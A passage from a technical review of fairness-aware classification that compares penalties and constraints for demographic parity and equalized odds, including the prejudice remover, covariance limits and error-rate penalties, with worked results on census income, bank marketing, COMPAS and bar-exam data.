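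At η = 30 the model's accuracy was 0.769, and it had lost more than nine tenths of its advantage over the constant classifier and five sixths of its information about income. It had also become less efficient by the measure Kamishima and colleagues used, which divides the information that predictions carry about gender by the information they carry about income. This ratio fell from 0.21 without the penalty to 0.16 at η = 15, then rose to 0.39 at η = 30. Between η = 15 and η = 30, the model lost a larger share of its information about income than of its information about gender.

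Kamishima and colleagues did not list the positive rates for men and women, but they can be estimated from the reported dependence on gender and the difference between the two rates. Without the penalty, logistic regression predicted a high income for about 26% of men and 7% of women. At η = 5 the figures were about 19% and 5%, and at η = 15 about 6% and 1%. The gap narrowed because the model predicted fewer high incomes in both groups. The women's rate fell from about a quarter of the men's to about a fifth, so women ended up slightly worse off relative to men.

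The last row of the table is an older method by Calders and Verwer, based on naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent once the label is known. Their version also lets each feature's distribution depend on gender. After training, it adjusts the assumed frequency of high incomes among men and women in small steps until the difference in positive rates disappears. If the model predicts fewer high earners than the data contain, the step raises the frequency for women, and otherwise it lowers the frequency for men. The method removed almost all of the gap and was more accurate than the prejudice remover at η = 15.

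### Equal averages, unequal decisions

*Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) examined why naive Bayes had done better. The prejudice remover's penalty uses average probabilities as a surrogate for final decisions, but two groups can have the same average probability and different rates of positive decisions. Calders and Verwer's naive Bayes method avoids this problem because it checks the final decisions.

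Kamishima and colleagues tested the explanation on 15,696 census records, 23.5% of which were for people with a high income. The plain logistic regression in this comparison did not use gender.

| Model | Accuracy | Difference in positive rates | Predicted high income | High earners found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.172 | 18.5% | 60% |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 0.814 | 0.056 | 5.0% | 21% |
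| Same penalty, computed on final decisions | 0.828 | 0.008 | 24.1% | 65% |
| Logistic regression with separate thresholds | 0.840 | 0.000 | 16.9% | 52% |

The original prejudice remover again very rarely predicted a high income. When it did, it was right 98.6% of the time, but it missed four fifths of the high earners. Above η = 100, it put everyone in the same class.

Computing the penalty on final decisions nearly removed the gap and raised accuracy. As explained earlier, this version has no usable gradient, so the researchers had to train it with a slower search that doesn't need one. They also set the penalty's weight to η = 10,000.

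The separate thresholds are the most informative comparison. The researchers trained one logistic regression on men and another on women, then changed the constant in each until the positive rates matched. The prejudice remover can use the same weights and constants, so it could have made exactly these predictions and lost about two points instead of five. Parity did not require the larger loss, so it came from what the penalty measures, from training that stopped at a poor solution, or from both.

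The low base rate probably made the problem worse. A model that loses information gives people probabilities closer to the average, and when the average is 0.24, few stay above 0.5. In a Dutch census data set with 60,420 records, where 47.6% of people were in high-income professions, the prejudice remover at η = 30 still predicted a high income for 32% of people. But it reduced the gap only slightly, from 0.171 to 0.161, while accuracy fell from 0.819 to 0.790. Separate thresholds closed that gap completely at an accuracy of 0.778.

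### How the penalty depends on group size

For small gaps, a simple formula shows how the penalty changes with the minority share, p. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' average probabilities. The minority's average is then (1 − p)Δ away from the overall average q, and the majority's is pΔ away on the other side. When a group's average is a small distance d from q, the expression in step 2 is roughly d²/(2q(1 − q)). Weighting the groups by their shares gives

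p(1 − p)²Δ² + (1 − p)p²Δ² = p(1 − p)Δ²

and therefore

penalty ≈ η × p(1 − p)Δ² / (2q(1 − q))

With the census figures, the formula puts the mutual information at 0.022, close to the exact 0.024.

The factor p(1 − p) also appears in the covariance that Zafar and colleagues limited. It is 0.22 when the minority is a third of the people and 0.0475 when it is 5%. To penalise the same gap equally, η must therefore be 4.7 times as large for the 5% minority, or 70 instead of 15, and 22 times as large for a 1% minority. In a shared model, a fixed η has less effect as the minority shrinks, like the covariance penalty in the lender example.

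The prejudice remover's separate weights change this result. Moving both groups' scores closes the gap with the least added log loss when only the two constants are adjusted. This added loss is roughly proportional to 1/(1/p + 1/(1 − p)), which is p(1 − p) again, assuming that a given change in score shifts the average probability by about the same amount in both groups. The benefit of closing the gap and the added loss then shrink together, so the same η removes about the same share of the gap at any group size. A small group therefore needs a larger η in a shared model, but not necessarily in the design that Kamishima and colleagues tested.

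Because the penalty squares Δ, halving the gap cuts the penalty to a quarter, and shrinking a gap that is already close to zero barely lowers it. If the unpenalised model has a gap in average probabilities, no finite η removes it completely. The lender's penalty on the absolute difference removed the gap once λ reached 0.37.

### A test on simulated data

Kamishima and colleagues argued in 2012 that their method has an advantage over naive Bayes because it can rely less on features tied to the group. To show this, they simulated 20,000 people in two equally likely groups. Each person's first feature was a random number ε, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second was ε + 1 in group 1 and ε − 1 in group 0. The label was positive if the two features added up to more than zero, which gives base rates of 69% in group 1 and 31% in group 0.

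Without the penalty, the model gave both features a weight of about 11. With η = 150 it learned these scores:

group 1: 56.1 × (first feature) − 54.1 × (second feature) + 53.6

group 0: 55.3 × (first feature) − 53.0 × (second feature) − 53.6

Substituting the definitions of the features into the score gives 2.0ε − 0.5 in group 1 and 2.3ε − 0.6 in group 0. The large weights cancel, and each group's constant offsets the shift in the second feature. The rule is therefore almost the same for both groups, predicting positive when ε is above about 0.25. Kamishima and colleagues took the slightly smaller weights on the second feature as a sign that the model tended to ignore features that depend on the group, but a weight of −54 is far from zero.

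That rule is right about 81% of the time, and no rule with equal positive rates can do much better on these data, because the base rates are 38 points apart. The penalty therefore worked as well as it could here. But the test is easy, because both features contain the same information about ε and the model is given each person's group. It does not show what happens when the feature tied to the group contains information that no other feature has. The results also became unstable above η = 200, which Kamishima and colleagues attribute to local minima.

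### Later comparisons

IBM's fairness toolkit, AIF360, still includes the prejudice remover, using a modified version of the 2012 code and a default weight of η = 1. Since η = 5 removed only about a quarter of the gap in the census data, someone who keeps the default may see little change in accuracy or fairness, and could wrongly conclude that achieving parity barely reduces accuracy.

Most later tests of the penalty use neural networks, so they are better evidence about the penalty than about logistic regression. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared the penalty with other training methods in a benchmark of 45,079 runs. Larger penalty weights generally produced smaller gaps between groups, but the gaps varied more between runs than accuracy did. A different measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness,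 though it did less well on images. The paper also found that published accuracies for the census income data differ by up to 17 points between papers, partly because researchers prepare the data differently. A loss of accuracy is therefore meaningful only relative to a baseline from the same experiment.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, ran the prejudice remover on more than a million US census records to predict who had public health insurance. When they compared two groups using predicted probabilities, the method kept the plain model's AUC of 81.2%, but there was little to correct because the groups' average probabilities differed from the overall average by less than 5%. For groups defined by combinations of traits such as sex, age and race, the AUC fell to 80.2%. On final decisions for these combined groups, the prejudice remover met none of the three limits they set,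 while separate thresholds met all three and lost at most half a point of accuracy. Kamishima and colleagues had identified this weakness with final decisions in 2017.

*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent version of the penalty that handles many groups at once. On the census income data, with 20 groups defined by race and sex, accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.834, 0.827 and 0.788 as the penalty's weight rose. Another penalty gave smaller differences in positive rates, but its accuracy fell to 0.602, well below that of a constant classifier.

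Small groups cause another problem in this kind of training, which estimates the group averages from a small batch of people at each step. In a batch of 100, a group that makes up 5% of the data has about five members, perhaps one of them with a positive label. Monnier and colleagues note that batches must be large enough to represent every group. Their results were weaker for equal opportunity, which uses only people with positive labels, and particularly for non-white groups.

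## A limit on covariance: income, bank marketing and a group of 0.8%

The prejudice remover needs to know each person's group at prediction, and its penalty is not convex. Zafar and colleagues avoided both problems in 2017 with a convex fairness constraint for shared models, which they tested on income and bank records. The constraint aims at demographic parity. Its surrogate is the covariance between a person's group and their score:

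minimise the log loss, subject to −c ≤ (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) sᵢ ≤ c

Here sᵢ is the score of person i, zᵢ is 1 if that person belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and z̄ is the average of zᵢ over all n people. The user chooses the limit c. A large c has no effect, and c = 0 forces the covariance to zero.

### Why the same limit is weaker for a small group

If the group in question is the minority, z̄ equals the minority share, p. The formula then multiplies each minority member's score by 1 − p and each majority member's score by −p. There are pn people in the minority and (1 − p)n in the majority, so the sum simplifies to

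covariance = p(1 − p) × (average minority score − average majority score)

A given gap in average scores therefore produces a smaller covariance when the minority is smaller. In the lender example the gap was 1.43, ignoring its sign. A limit of c = 0.02 would have these effects:

| Minority share (p) | Covariance with no limit | Largest gap in average scores that c = 0.02 allows | Lender's accuracy under the limit |
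|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.08 | 65% |
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 65% |
| 5% | 0.068 | 0.42 | 65% |
| 1% | 0.014 | 2.02 | 80% |

At a minority share of 1%, the unconstrained model already satisfies the limit, so the limit has no effect. Like a fixed penalty weight, a fixed limit can therefore make it look as if parity doesn't reduce accuracy when a group is very small. Setting c = 0 avoids this, because it requires equal average scores at any group size. To allow a gap of g instead, the user can set c to p(1 − p)g.

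The two real data sets differ in the same way. In the plots in the longer 2019 version of Zafar and colleagues' paper, the covariance reaches about 0.4 for income, where women are 32% of the records, and about 0.1 for the bank, where the smaller group is 5%. Dividing by p(1 − p) gives gaps in average scores of about 1.8 and 2.2, so the bank data have the larger gap despite the smaller covariance. A covariance limit of 0.1 would therefore be strict for income but do almost nothing for the bank.

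### Same features, different cost

Before turning to real data, Zafar and colleagues simulated 4,000 people, each with two features, and gave half of the people positive labels. They made two versions of this dataset that differed only in how closely group membership followed the features that predict the label.

| Link between group and label | Limit | Accuracy | Positive rates in the two groups |
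|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | none | 0.87 | 33% and 74% |
| Weaker | loose | 0.82 | 44% and 62% |
| Weaker | tight | 0.74 | 50% and 51% |
| Stronger | none | 0.87 | 21% and 87% |
| Stronger | loose | 0.71 | 38% and 62% |
| Stronger | tight | 0.60 | 47% and 46% |

A constant classifier would be right half the time, so the features add 37 percentage points of accuracy. Near-parity removes 13 of those points in the first version and 27 in the second. In both, the constraint rotates the decision boundary by shifting weight from one feature to the other. The boundary has to turn further when the direction that predicts the label is closer to the direction that separates the groups.

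### Income and bank records

The income data cover 45,222 people, and the model predicts who earns more than $50,000. The bank data cover 41,188 clients, and the model predicts who will subscribe to a term deposit. In the bank data, Zafar and colleagues compared clients aged 25 to 60 with all other clients. They randomly split each data set five times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results.

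| | Income | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | Women, 32.5% | Under 25 or over 60, 4.8% |
| Base rate, smaller / larger group | 11% / 31% | 34% / 10% |
| Positive rate with no constraint, smaller / larger group | 8% / 26% | 25% / 6% |
| Accuracy with no constraint | 0.846 | 0.911 |
| Accuracy of a constant classifier | 0.752 | 0.887 |

The accuracies of the constrained models appear only in plots. They lie between about 0.79 and 0.85 for income and between about 0.90 and 0.91 for the bank, so parity lowered accuracy by at most about six points on the income data and about one point on the bank data. One point is still a large part of the 2.4 points that the bank's model gains over a constant classifier.

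The constrained models were about as accurate as the prejudice remover at the same gap in positive rates, slightly more accurate on the income data and slightly less accurate on the bank data. Separate thresholds for each group gave the best results on both.

#### Who gained and who lost

On the income data, the constraint moved men from positive to negative predictions and women from negative to positive. On the bank data, it moved clients under 25 or over 60 from positive to negative, but hardly anyone aged 25 to 60 the other way. Zafar and colleagues explain that moving people mostly in one direction reduced accuracy less.

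The reason is the difference in group sizes. The smaller group at the bank has 1,978 people, so lowering its positive rate by one percentage point means changing about 20 decisions. Raising the rate of the 39,210 others by one point means changing 392. Closing the gap by lowering the smaller group's rate from 25% to 6% changes about 380 decisions, or 0.9% of the total. Even if all of these changes turned correct predictions into mistakes, accuracy would fall by less than a point. On the income data, a one-point change takes 147 decisions for women or 305 for men, which is close enough for the model to adjust both rates.

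More generally, suppose a rule that can use group membership must equalize the groups' positive rates with as few errors as possible. Approving someone whose probability q of a positive outcome is below 0.5 adds 1 − 2q errors on average and raises the positive rate of a group of size m by 1/m. Errors are fewest when changing either group's positive rate by one more point would add the same number of errors, so m(1 − 2q), with q at the group's threshold, must have the same absolute value in both groups. Each group's threshold therefore moves away from 0.5 by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size. The smaller group's threshold moves 20 times as far as the larger group's in the bank data, but only twice as far in the income data. A shared model can approximate these separate thresholds only if its other features indicate group membership, as the bank's features evidently did for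 age.

Nearly all of the adjustment fell on the small group because it was small. The group lost positive predictions because it started with the higher rate, and it would have gained them if it had started with the lower rate.

#### Parity without taking anything away

Zafar and colleagues pointed out that a bank may want to find new subscribers rather than give up likely ones. They proposed minimizing the covariance instead, while keeping the log loss within a factor of 1 + γ of its minimum. Log loss normally has a single minimum, so γ = 0 returns the original model, although they described that setting as giving the greatest fairness possible with no loss of accuracy.

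A stricter version also protects individuals by requiring that everyone outside the 25–60 age range who originally had a positive prediction keep a positive score. Training then reached parity by adding positive predictions in both age groups, and accuracy was lower than in the less strict version for the same gap in positive rates.

On these data, this loss was unavoidable for any model that reached parity by raising only the larger group's rate of positive predictions. If the rate for clients outside the 25–60 range stays at 25%, the model must also predict that 25% of the others, about 9,800 people, will subscribe. Only 3,970 people in the larger group subscribed, so at least 5,800 of those predictions would be wrong. Accuracy therefore could not exceed 86%, which is below the 88.7% from predicting that nobody subscribes.

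### Five racial categories and a group of 0.8%

Zafar and colleagues also applied the constraint to race in the income data. They compared each of the five racial categories with everyone else, which gives five covariances, each with its own limit.

| Category | Records | Share of data | High earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38,903 | 86.0% | 26% |
| Black | 4,228 | 9.3% | 13% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,303 | 2.9% | 28% |
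| American Indian | 435 | 1.0% | 12% |
| Other | 353 | 0.8% | 13% |

Here each category's limit is the same fraction of its own unconstrained covariance, rather than a single value of c for all categories. Since p(1 − p) appears in both the limit and the covariance, it cancels out, and the limit reduces each category's gap in average scores by the same proportion. The constraint therefore affects small categories too, unlike the lender's 1% minority.

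As the limits on covariance tightened, the positive rates became nearly equal, and the paper describes the loss of accuracy as modest. The exception, mentioned in a footnote, was the category "Other", which did not reach parity. The paper attributes this to the category having too few records to estimate the covariance accurately.

About 247 of the group's 353 records go to the training set and 106 to the test set. In a test group of that size, chance alone shifts a positive rate of 20% by about four points in either direction, so even a fair model could appear to miss parity in a single split. But the group's small size may not fully explain the result, because the American Indian category was only slightly larger and the footnote does not mention it. The surrogate may also be partly responsible.

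### What average scores leave out

Zafar and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that zero covariance does not guarantee parity. They claimed the converse, that parity makes the covariance roughly zero in a large enough training set, but this does not always hold. The lender's approval rates became equal while the average scores were still 0.42 apart.

On their own data, the surrogate worked well for shared models. The gap in positive rates shrank along with the covariance on both the training and test data. The surrogate worked less well in other settings, such as the income data that Lipton and colleagues used.

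The surrogate also did worse on income when Zafar and colleagues let the model use gender. The constrained model then had an accuracy of 0.839 but left a gap of 9 points, half of the original 18. Separate thresholds reduced the gap to one point at an accuracy of 0.828. Adding a constant to every woman's score equalises the averages, but men's and women's scores can still be spread differently. The same approach worked on the bank data, with a gap of one point and an accuracy of 0.908.

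#### Small scores look fair

Another weakness of average scores is that they depend on the scale of the weights. Dividing all the weights and the constant by 10 makes every score a tenth as large but keeps its sign, so no decision changes, yet the covariance also falls to a tenth. Making a model less confident therefore lowers a linear surrogate, as does treating the groups more alike. Log loss counteracts this because it is higher when the probabilities are too close to 0.5, but a strong enough penalty can outweigh it.

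Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, show where the linear surrogate comes from. Counting positive predictions exactly requires a variable for each person that is 1 if their score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Finding the best weights with such variables is computationally very hard. If the variables can take any value and are only loosely tied to the scores, the difference in counts becomes a difference in average scores.

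They then simulated 200 people with two features, using a procedure from Zafar and colleagues. They held one weight at zero and plotted the penalised objective as the other weight varied. With the linear surrogate, the objective was lowest when the second weight was also close to zero, where the model ignores the features. Their own surrogate, which approximates the log loss and the count together, followed the true objective more closely and kept the useful weight further from zero.

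This plot probably exaggerates the problem. Only one weight can vary, so the penalty is proportional to the size of that weight, and the model can reduce the gap in average scores only by shrinking the weight. A model with several free weights can instead offset one feature against another, as the simulated models did when their boundaries rotated. The result applies most directly to data like the lender's, where no other feature can offset credit history.

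*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) compared several surrogates with the true gap in positive rates, using simulated data with two features and decision boundaries of varying slope and position. For many boundaries, the linear surrogate was quite different from the true gap. The paper proposed replacing each score s with tanh(k × max(0, s)), which is zero for negative scores and levels off at 1 for positive ones. With k = 3, scores of 1 and 7 both count as about 1, so a few extreme scores can no longer hide a gap. A larger k matches the true count more closely but makes the function's slope less useful for training.

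*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020), which Padh and colleagues cite, had already found that a model can satisfy several common surrogates and remain unfair. Its method still uses a convex surrogate, but as a penalty, and searches for a penalty weight at which the model is provably fair. The search works because the surrogate changes continuously with the weight, although the proof places strong conditions on the classifier.

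#### When an exact count does worse

A surrogate that matches the count more closely does not always do better on new data. Deza and colleagues found that models trained on the exact count, or on a close approximation of it, often put many people's scores very near the threshold. This satisfies the constraint on the training data, but a slight change in someone's features can flip the prediction, so the gap reopens on the test data. The linear surrogate avoids this because it depends on how far scores lie from the threshold.

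They solve this by requiring similar positive rates at several thresholds, even though the final model uses only one. They tested the method on 1,000 celebrity photographs, predicting who was smiling, with sex as the protected attribute. The exact method gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness on the training half. On the test half, their approximation with 15 thresholds did about as well and reached smaller gaps than the linear surrogate could.

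### A penalty for groups that nobody recorded

All of these methods need to know each person's group during training. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, designed a penalty for data in which group membership is missing and there may be more features than people. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group from features that seem related to it.
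2. Subtract from every feature the part that these probabilities predict.
3. Train a logistic regression on the adjusted features and the estimated probabilities, with a penalty on the association between predictions and estimated group.

The penalty adds up the differences between the predicted probabilities in each group and the overall average, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared group totals. With two groups and known membership, this equals √2 × n × p(1 − p) × the gap in average probabilities. The log loss is also summed over all n people, so n does not affect the balance between the two terms. The paper calls the measure correlation-based, but it contains the same factor p(1 − p) as the covariance, so a fixed λ is weaker for a small minority here too.

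#### Results on criminal records

Lin and Booth tested the penalty on 11,750 US criminal records from the COMPAS data set, which researchers use to predict who will reoffend. They grouped people as African or non-African and averaged the results over five random splits.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.681 | 0.171 |
| Constraint using recorded race | 0.674 | 0.122 |
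| Penalty using estimated race, λ = 0.3 | 0.678 | 0.132 |
| Removing features related to race | 0.595 | 0.185 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, less than its standard deviation of one point across the splits. But it removed less than a quarter of the gap, so the result does not show that parity would require only a small loss of accuracy. The gap for the paper's own method is also a substitute measure based on estimated groups, and may not be directly comparable with the others. Removing the related features lowered accuracy by nearly nine points and left a slightly larger gap.

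Race was hard to infer, which is one likely reason the effect was modest. The estimate of race had an AUC of 0.62, close to the 0.59 for gender in the graduate admissions data, where a shared model also did little to close the gap. On the income data, accuracy fell from 0.856 to 0.837 with the same λ, but it varied so much between splits (standard deviation 0.039) that the size of the loss is very uncertain.

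#### Which feature does the predicting

A simulation by Lin and Booth isolates the effect of the features, and its results fit the lender's case. It has 1,000 people in two groups of about equal size and three yes-or-no features, two of which are more common in one group than in the other. When the label depended mostly on one of those two features, raising λ from 0 to 3 increased the error rate from about 10% to 30%. When it depended mostly on the third feature, the error rate stayed between about 18% and 25%.

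Feature selection can add to the problem when there are many features. In another simulation, with 100 people and 104 features, one feature differed greatly between the groups but had no effect on the outcome. The selection method kept it in about half of the runs, which made predictions under the fairness constraint worse.

#### A smaller loss, if the group is known

Lin and Booth also derive the exact loss for a linear regression with one feature. Suppose the feature's average is higher by μ in one group, and the outcome rises by β for each unit of the feature. Subtracting each group's average from the feature then reduces the variance it explains by β²p(1 − p)μ². With μ and β fixed, the loss gets smaller as the minority share does, as in the formula that Divol and Gaucher cite.

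The calculation assumes known group membership, so it describes a group-aware rule and does not contradict the result for the lender's shared model.

When a minority is small, the adjustment reduces accuracy less if group membership is known, but the minority is harder to identify if membership is unknown. According to the paper, if two groups are the same size, a gap of 3.3 standard deviations between their averages on a normally distributed feature is enough to identify at least 95% of each group correctly. The figure rises to 4.6 for a minority of 5% and 5.1 for a minority of 1%, because a doubtful case is more likely to belong to the majority.

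## Penalties on error rates: recidivism and bar-exam data

The penalties and constraints discussed so far target demographic parity, which ignores people's true labels. In *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, Bechavod and Ligett (2017) designed penalties for equalized odds instead. They were responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was about as accurate for Black defendants as for white ones but made different mistakes. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants.

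### Comparing people with the same label

The false positive rate concerns only truly negative people, so the first penalty compares the two groups' average scores among them:

false positive penalty = | average score of true negatives in group 1 − average score of true negatives in group 0 |

The second penalty makes the same comparison among true positives. Bechavod and Ligett also tried a version that squares each difference instead of taking its absolute value. Both versions are convex, and the full objective is

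minimise total log loss + c × (false positive penalty) + c × (true positive penalty) + q × (sum of squared weights)

The last term is a standard way to discourage large weights that fit chance patterns in the training data. Because the log loss is summed over everyone in the data, a given value of c has less effect in a larger data set.

Each fairness penalty is zero when the weights satisfy one linear equation. Even a very large c therefore imposes only two equations, and a model with 10 or 17 features can usually satisfy them in many ways. The lender's model had only one equation to satisfy, but only one feature differed between the groups, so the model had to drop that feature.

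Bechavod and Ligett also include group membership as a feature, and its weight adds the same constant to every score in one group. Suppose the minority's average score is lower than the majority's by 1.0 among true negatives and by 1.4 among true positives. Adding 1.2 to every minority score leaves differences of only 0.2, in opposite directions, so the other weights have to change only enough to remove those. As in the lender example, shifting one group's scores reduces overall accuracy only slightly when that group is small.

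#### Why not adjust the decisions afterwards?

Bechavod and Ligett use a small example to argue for building fairness into training. Half of the people have a positive label. Group membership matches the label 90% of the time, and another yes-or-no feature matches it 80% of the time, independently of group given the label. The most accurate rule uses group membership alone and is right 90% of the time, but it is as unfair as possible. Someone who sees only that rule's decisions and each person's group must ignore both to equalise the error rates, which reduces accuracy to 50%.

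Training with the penalty does better. Among people with the same label, the other feature is equally common in both groups, so the gap in average scores equals the weight on group membership. A strong penalty pushes that weight towards zero, so the model relies on the other feature and is right 80% of the time.

However, this example does not count against Hardt and colleagues' proposal to set a separate threshold on the scores for each group. A logistic regression fitted to these data gives scores of 3.6 and 0.8 in one group and −0.8 and −3.6 in the other. In each group, people who have the other feature get the higher score. Thresholds of 2.2 and −2.2 separate them from people who don't, and also give 80% accuracy with equal error rates. The information is lost only if someone discards the scores and keeps the decisions.

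### How much one person can move the penalty

These penalties give each group's average equal weight, however few people it covers. In the earlier example, with 10,000 people, a 5% minority and equal base rates, the averages cover 50 minority and 950 majority members among actual positives, and 450 and 8,550 among actual negatives. In both cases, one minority member again counts 19 times as much as one majority member.

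For a given gap between the groups, these penalties stay the same as the minority shrinks, whereas the covariance that Zafar and colleagues limited gets smaller. If the minority halves in size, each of its members has twice the influence on the penalty.

This protects a small group from being ignored, but it also makes the model sensitive to a few people. If the penalty has a weight of 0.05 relative to the average log loss, the absolute version contributes a gradient of size 0.05/50, or 0.001, to the score of each truly positive minority member. The log loss on that person's own label contributes at most 1/10,000, a tenth as much. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 50 of them has a standard deviation of about 0.28 across samples, so training may reduce accuracy to close a gap that arose by chance.

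### Recidivism: one point of accuracy

Bechavod and Ligett trained models with gradually increasing values of c and kept the one with the lowest sum of error rate, gap in false positive rates and gap in true positive rates on the training data. They measured its performance on separate test data and averaged the results over five random splits.

The COMPAS sample covers 5,278 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. The model uses five features, including race, to predict who will reoffend within two years.

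| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.672 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Absolute penalty | 0.654 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Squared penalty | 0.661 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Constraint of Zafar and colleagues | 0.661 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.645 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The squared penalty nearly removed both gaps and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. *Reranking individuals* (2024) describes a COMPAS file of the same size in which 52% of people have the more common label, so always predicting that label would be right about 52% of the time. The features add about 15 points to that baseline, and the 1.1-point loss is a small part of that gain.

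Penalising one gap also reduced the other. When the absolute penalty applied only to false positives, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.30 to 0.04. A shift in one group's scores would have this effect, since it moves that group's true and false positive rates in the same direction.

The last two rows come from Zafar and colleagues, who tested a second constraint of their own, based on the scores of misclassified people. According to Bechavod and Ligett, those results benefited from settings chosen after looking at the test data, but the models lacked the guard against large weights. The thresholds also reached smaller gaps than the penalties did. For a closer comparison, Bechavod and Ligett note that adjusting their own model's decisions afterwards could bring both gaps to 0.01 at an accuracy of 0.659.

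All of these rates depend on the labels, which is a particular problem with COMPAS. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that the data record new arrests rather than new crimes. Many crimes go undetected, and some groups are more likely to be arrested than others that offend at the same rate. A model with equal error rates for predicting arrests may therefore have unequal error rates for predicting crimes.

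### Income and loan defaults

Bechavod and Ligett tested three larger data sets, training on 30% of each because their software was unstable with more. In this table, the figures after the arrow are for the absolute and squared penalties. The constant classifier's accuracies are approximate because they come from other versions of the data.

| Prediction (protected trait) | Accuracy | False positive gap | True positive gap | Constant classifier |
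|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (gender) | 0.800 → 0.776 / 0.783 | 0.08 → 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.39 → 0.04 / 0.09 | 0.75 |
| Credit card default (gender) | 0.807 → 0.807 / 0.806 | 0.01 → 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Passing the bar exam (race) | 0.951 → 0.950 / 0.950 | 0.16 → 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 |

Accuracy fell more on the income data than on the other three data sets. The unpenalised model was about five points more accurate than a constant classifier, and the absolute penalty removed half of that advantage. The income data also had the largest gap between groups, a 39-point difference between the model's true positive rates for men and women. The squared penalty reduced accuracy less but left more of the gap because, like the prejudice remover, it has less effect as the gap narrows.

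Bechavod and Ligett's model selection also favours large reductions in the gaps, because it counts one point off either gap as much as one point of accuracy. By that standard, predicting a low income for everyone would score about 0.25, all of it from errors, and beat both penalised models, whose test results add up to 0.26 for the absolute penalty and 0.31 for the squared one. For COMPAS, the penalised model is clearly better, since the constant classifier would score 0.48 and the squared penalty 0.39.

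In the credit card default data, the penalty hardly changed accuracy or much else. Without it, the model's results on these measures were already almost equal for men and women, so we can learn little from these data about how much accuracy falls when a penalty closes a large gap.

### Do average scores capture enough?

Like the covariance constraint, these penalties compare only average scores. On COMPAS, the averages tracked the true gaps well. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (Do, Putzel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a penalty that also compares individuals. It averages the squared difference in scores over every pair of people with the same label but from different groups. This average equals the squared gap in average scores plus the variance of the differences.

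With the extra term, Do and colleagues can prove that a small penalty guarantees a small gap in average probabilities. But the term also makes the penalty smaller when everyone gets similar scores. If the scores in both groups have the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 2 instead of zero, so it keeps shrinking the weights even when the groups are already alike. Do and colleagues acknowledge that setting all weights to zero satisfies their fairness criteria.

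They compared their penalty with Bechavod and Ligett's squared penalty and several other methods on five data sets with yes-or-no labels, including income and COMPAS. Their own penalty was generally among the best at keeping log loss low while reducing the difference in log loss between groups.

### A bar exam that almost everyone passes

The bar-exam result looks like the best of the four. The model predicts whether a law student will pass the exam required to practise law, so a false positive is a student who fails after the model predicted a pass. The penalty removed a 16-point gap in false positive rates and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point.

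Most students pass, however. The data come from a study of people who started law school in the United States in 1991. *Predictors of Bar Passage* (1998), the original report, counts everyone who passed within the study period, on any attempt:

| | White students | Students of colour | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 18,664 | 3,222 | 21,886 |
| Did not pass | 621 | 579 | 1,200 |
| Pass rate | 96.7% | 84.8% | 94.8% |

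A classifier that predicts "pass" for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time, and both of its gaps would be zero. The penalised models scored 95.0%, which is roughly 30 more correct predictions than that classifier would make on each test set of about 14,600 students. The unpenalised model made about 43 more than that classifier would.

The comparison can't be exact because Bechavod and Ligett did not report the pass rate or racial shares for their version of the data, which had 20,839 students. If 95.0% of those students passed, the penalised models would have no advantage over the constant classifier. The pass rate is unlikely to be much lower. Some versions of the data record only whether students passed on the first try, with a pass rate of about 90%. An accuracy of 0.951 would then be about five points above the constant classifier, but logistic regression has beaten that classifier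 by only about one point on such labels.

Another analysis suggests why the model would predict "pass" so often. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) fitted a logistic regression to eventual bar passage, using test scores, college grades, socioeconomic status, gender and race. Only about 3% of white applicants had a predicted chance of passing below 90%. With a threshold of 0.5, such a model predicts that nearly everyone will pass.

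Bechavod and Ligett's unpenalised model had a 16-point gap, so it was not a constant classifier. It must have predicted failure for at least 16% of the failing students in one group. The penalised model may have closed the gap by identifying failing students equally well in both groups, or by identifying hardly any. The accuracy and the two gaps would look almost the same either way, so this result is weak evidence that enforcing equalized odds reduces accuracy only slightly.

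The table of pass rates also shows how base rates change one person's influence. If the model compares white students with all others, the minority share is about 16%, and a minority student who passes counts about six times as much in the true positive penalty as a white student who passes. But the false positive penalty depends only on students who fail, and nearly half of them are students of colour, so students from the two groups count almost equally in it.

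### The same exam, with 15 points lost

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports a very different result on another version of the bar-exam data. Adjusting for demographic parity lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 14.8 points, from 91.3% to 76.5%. It also reduced the gap in predicted pass rates between white and other students from 0.329 to 0.010.

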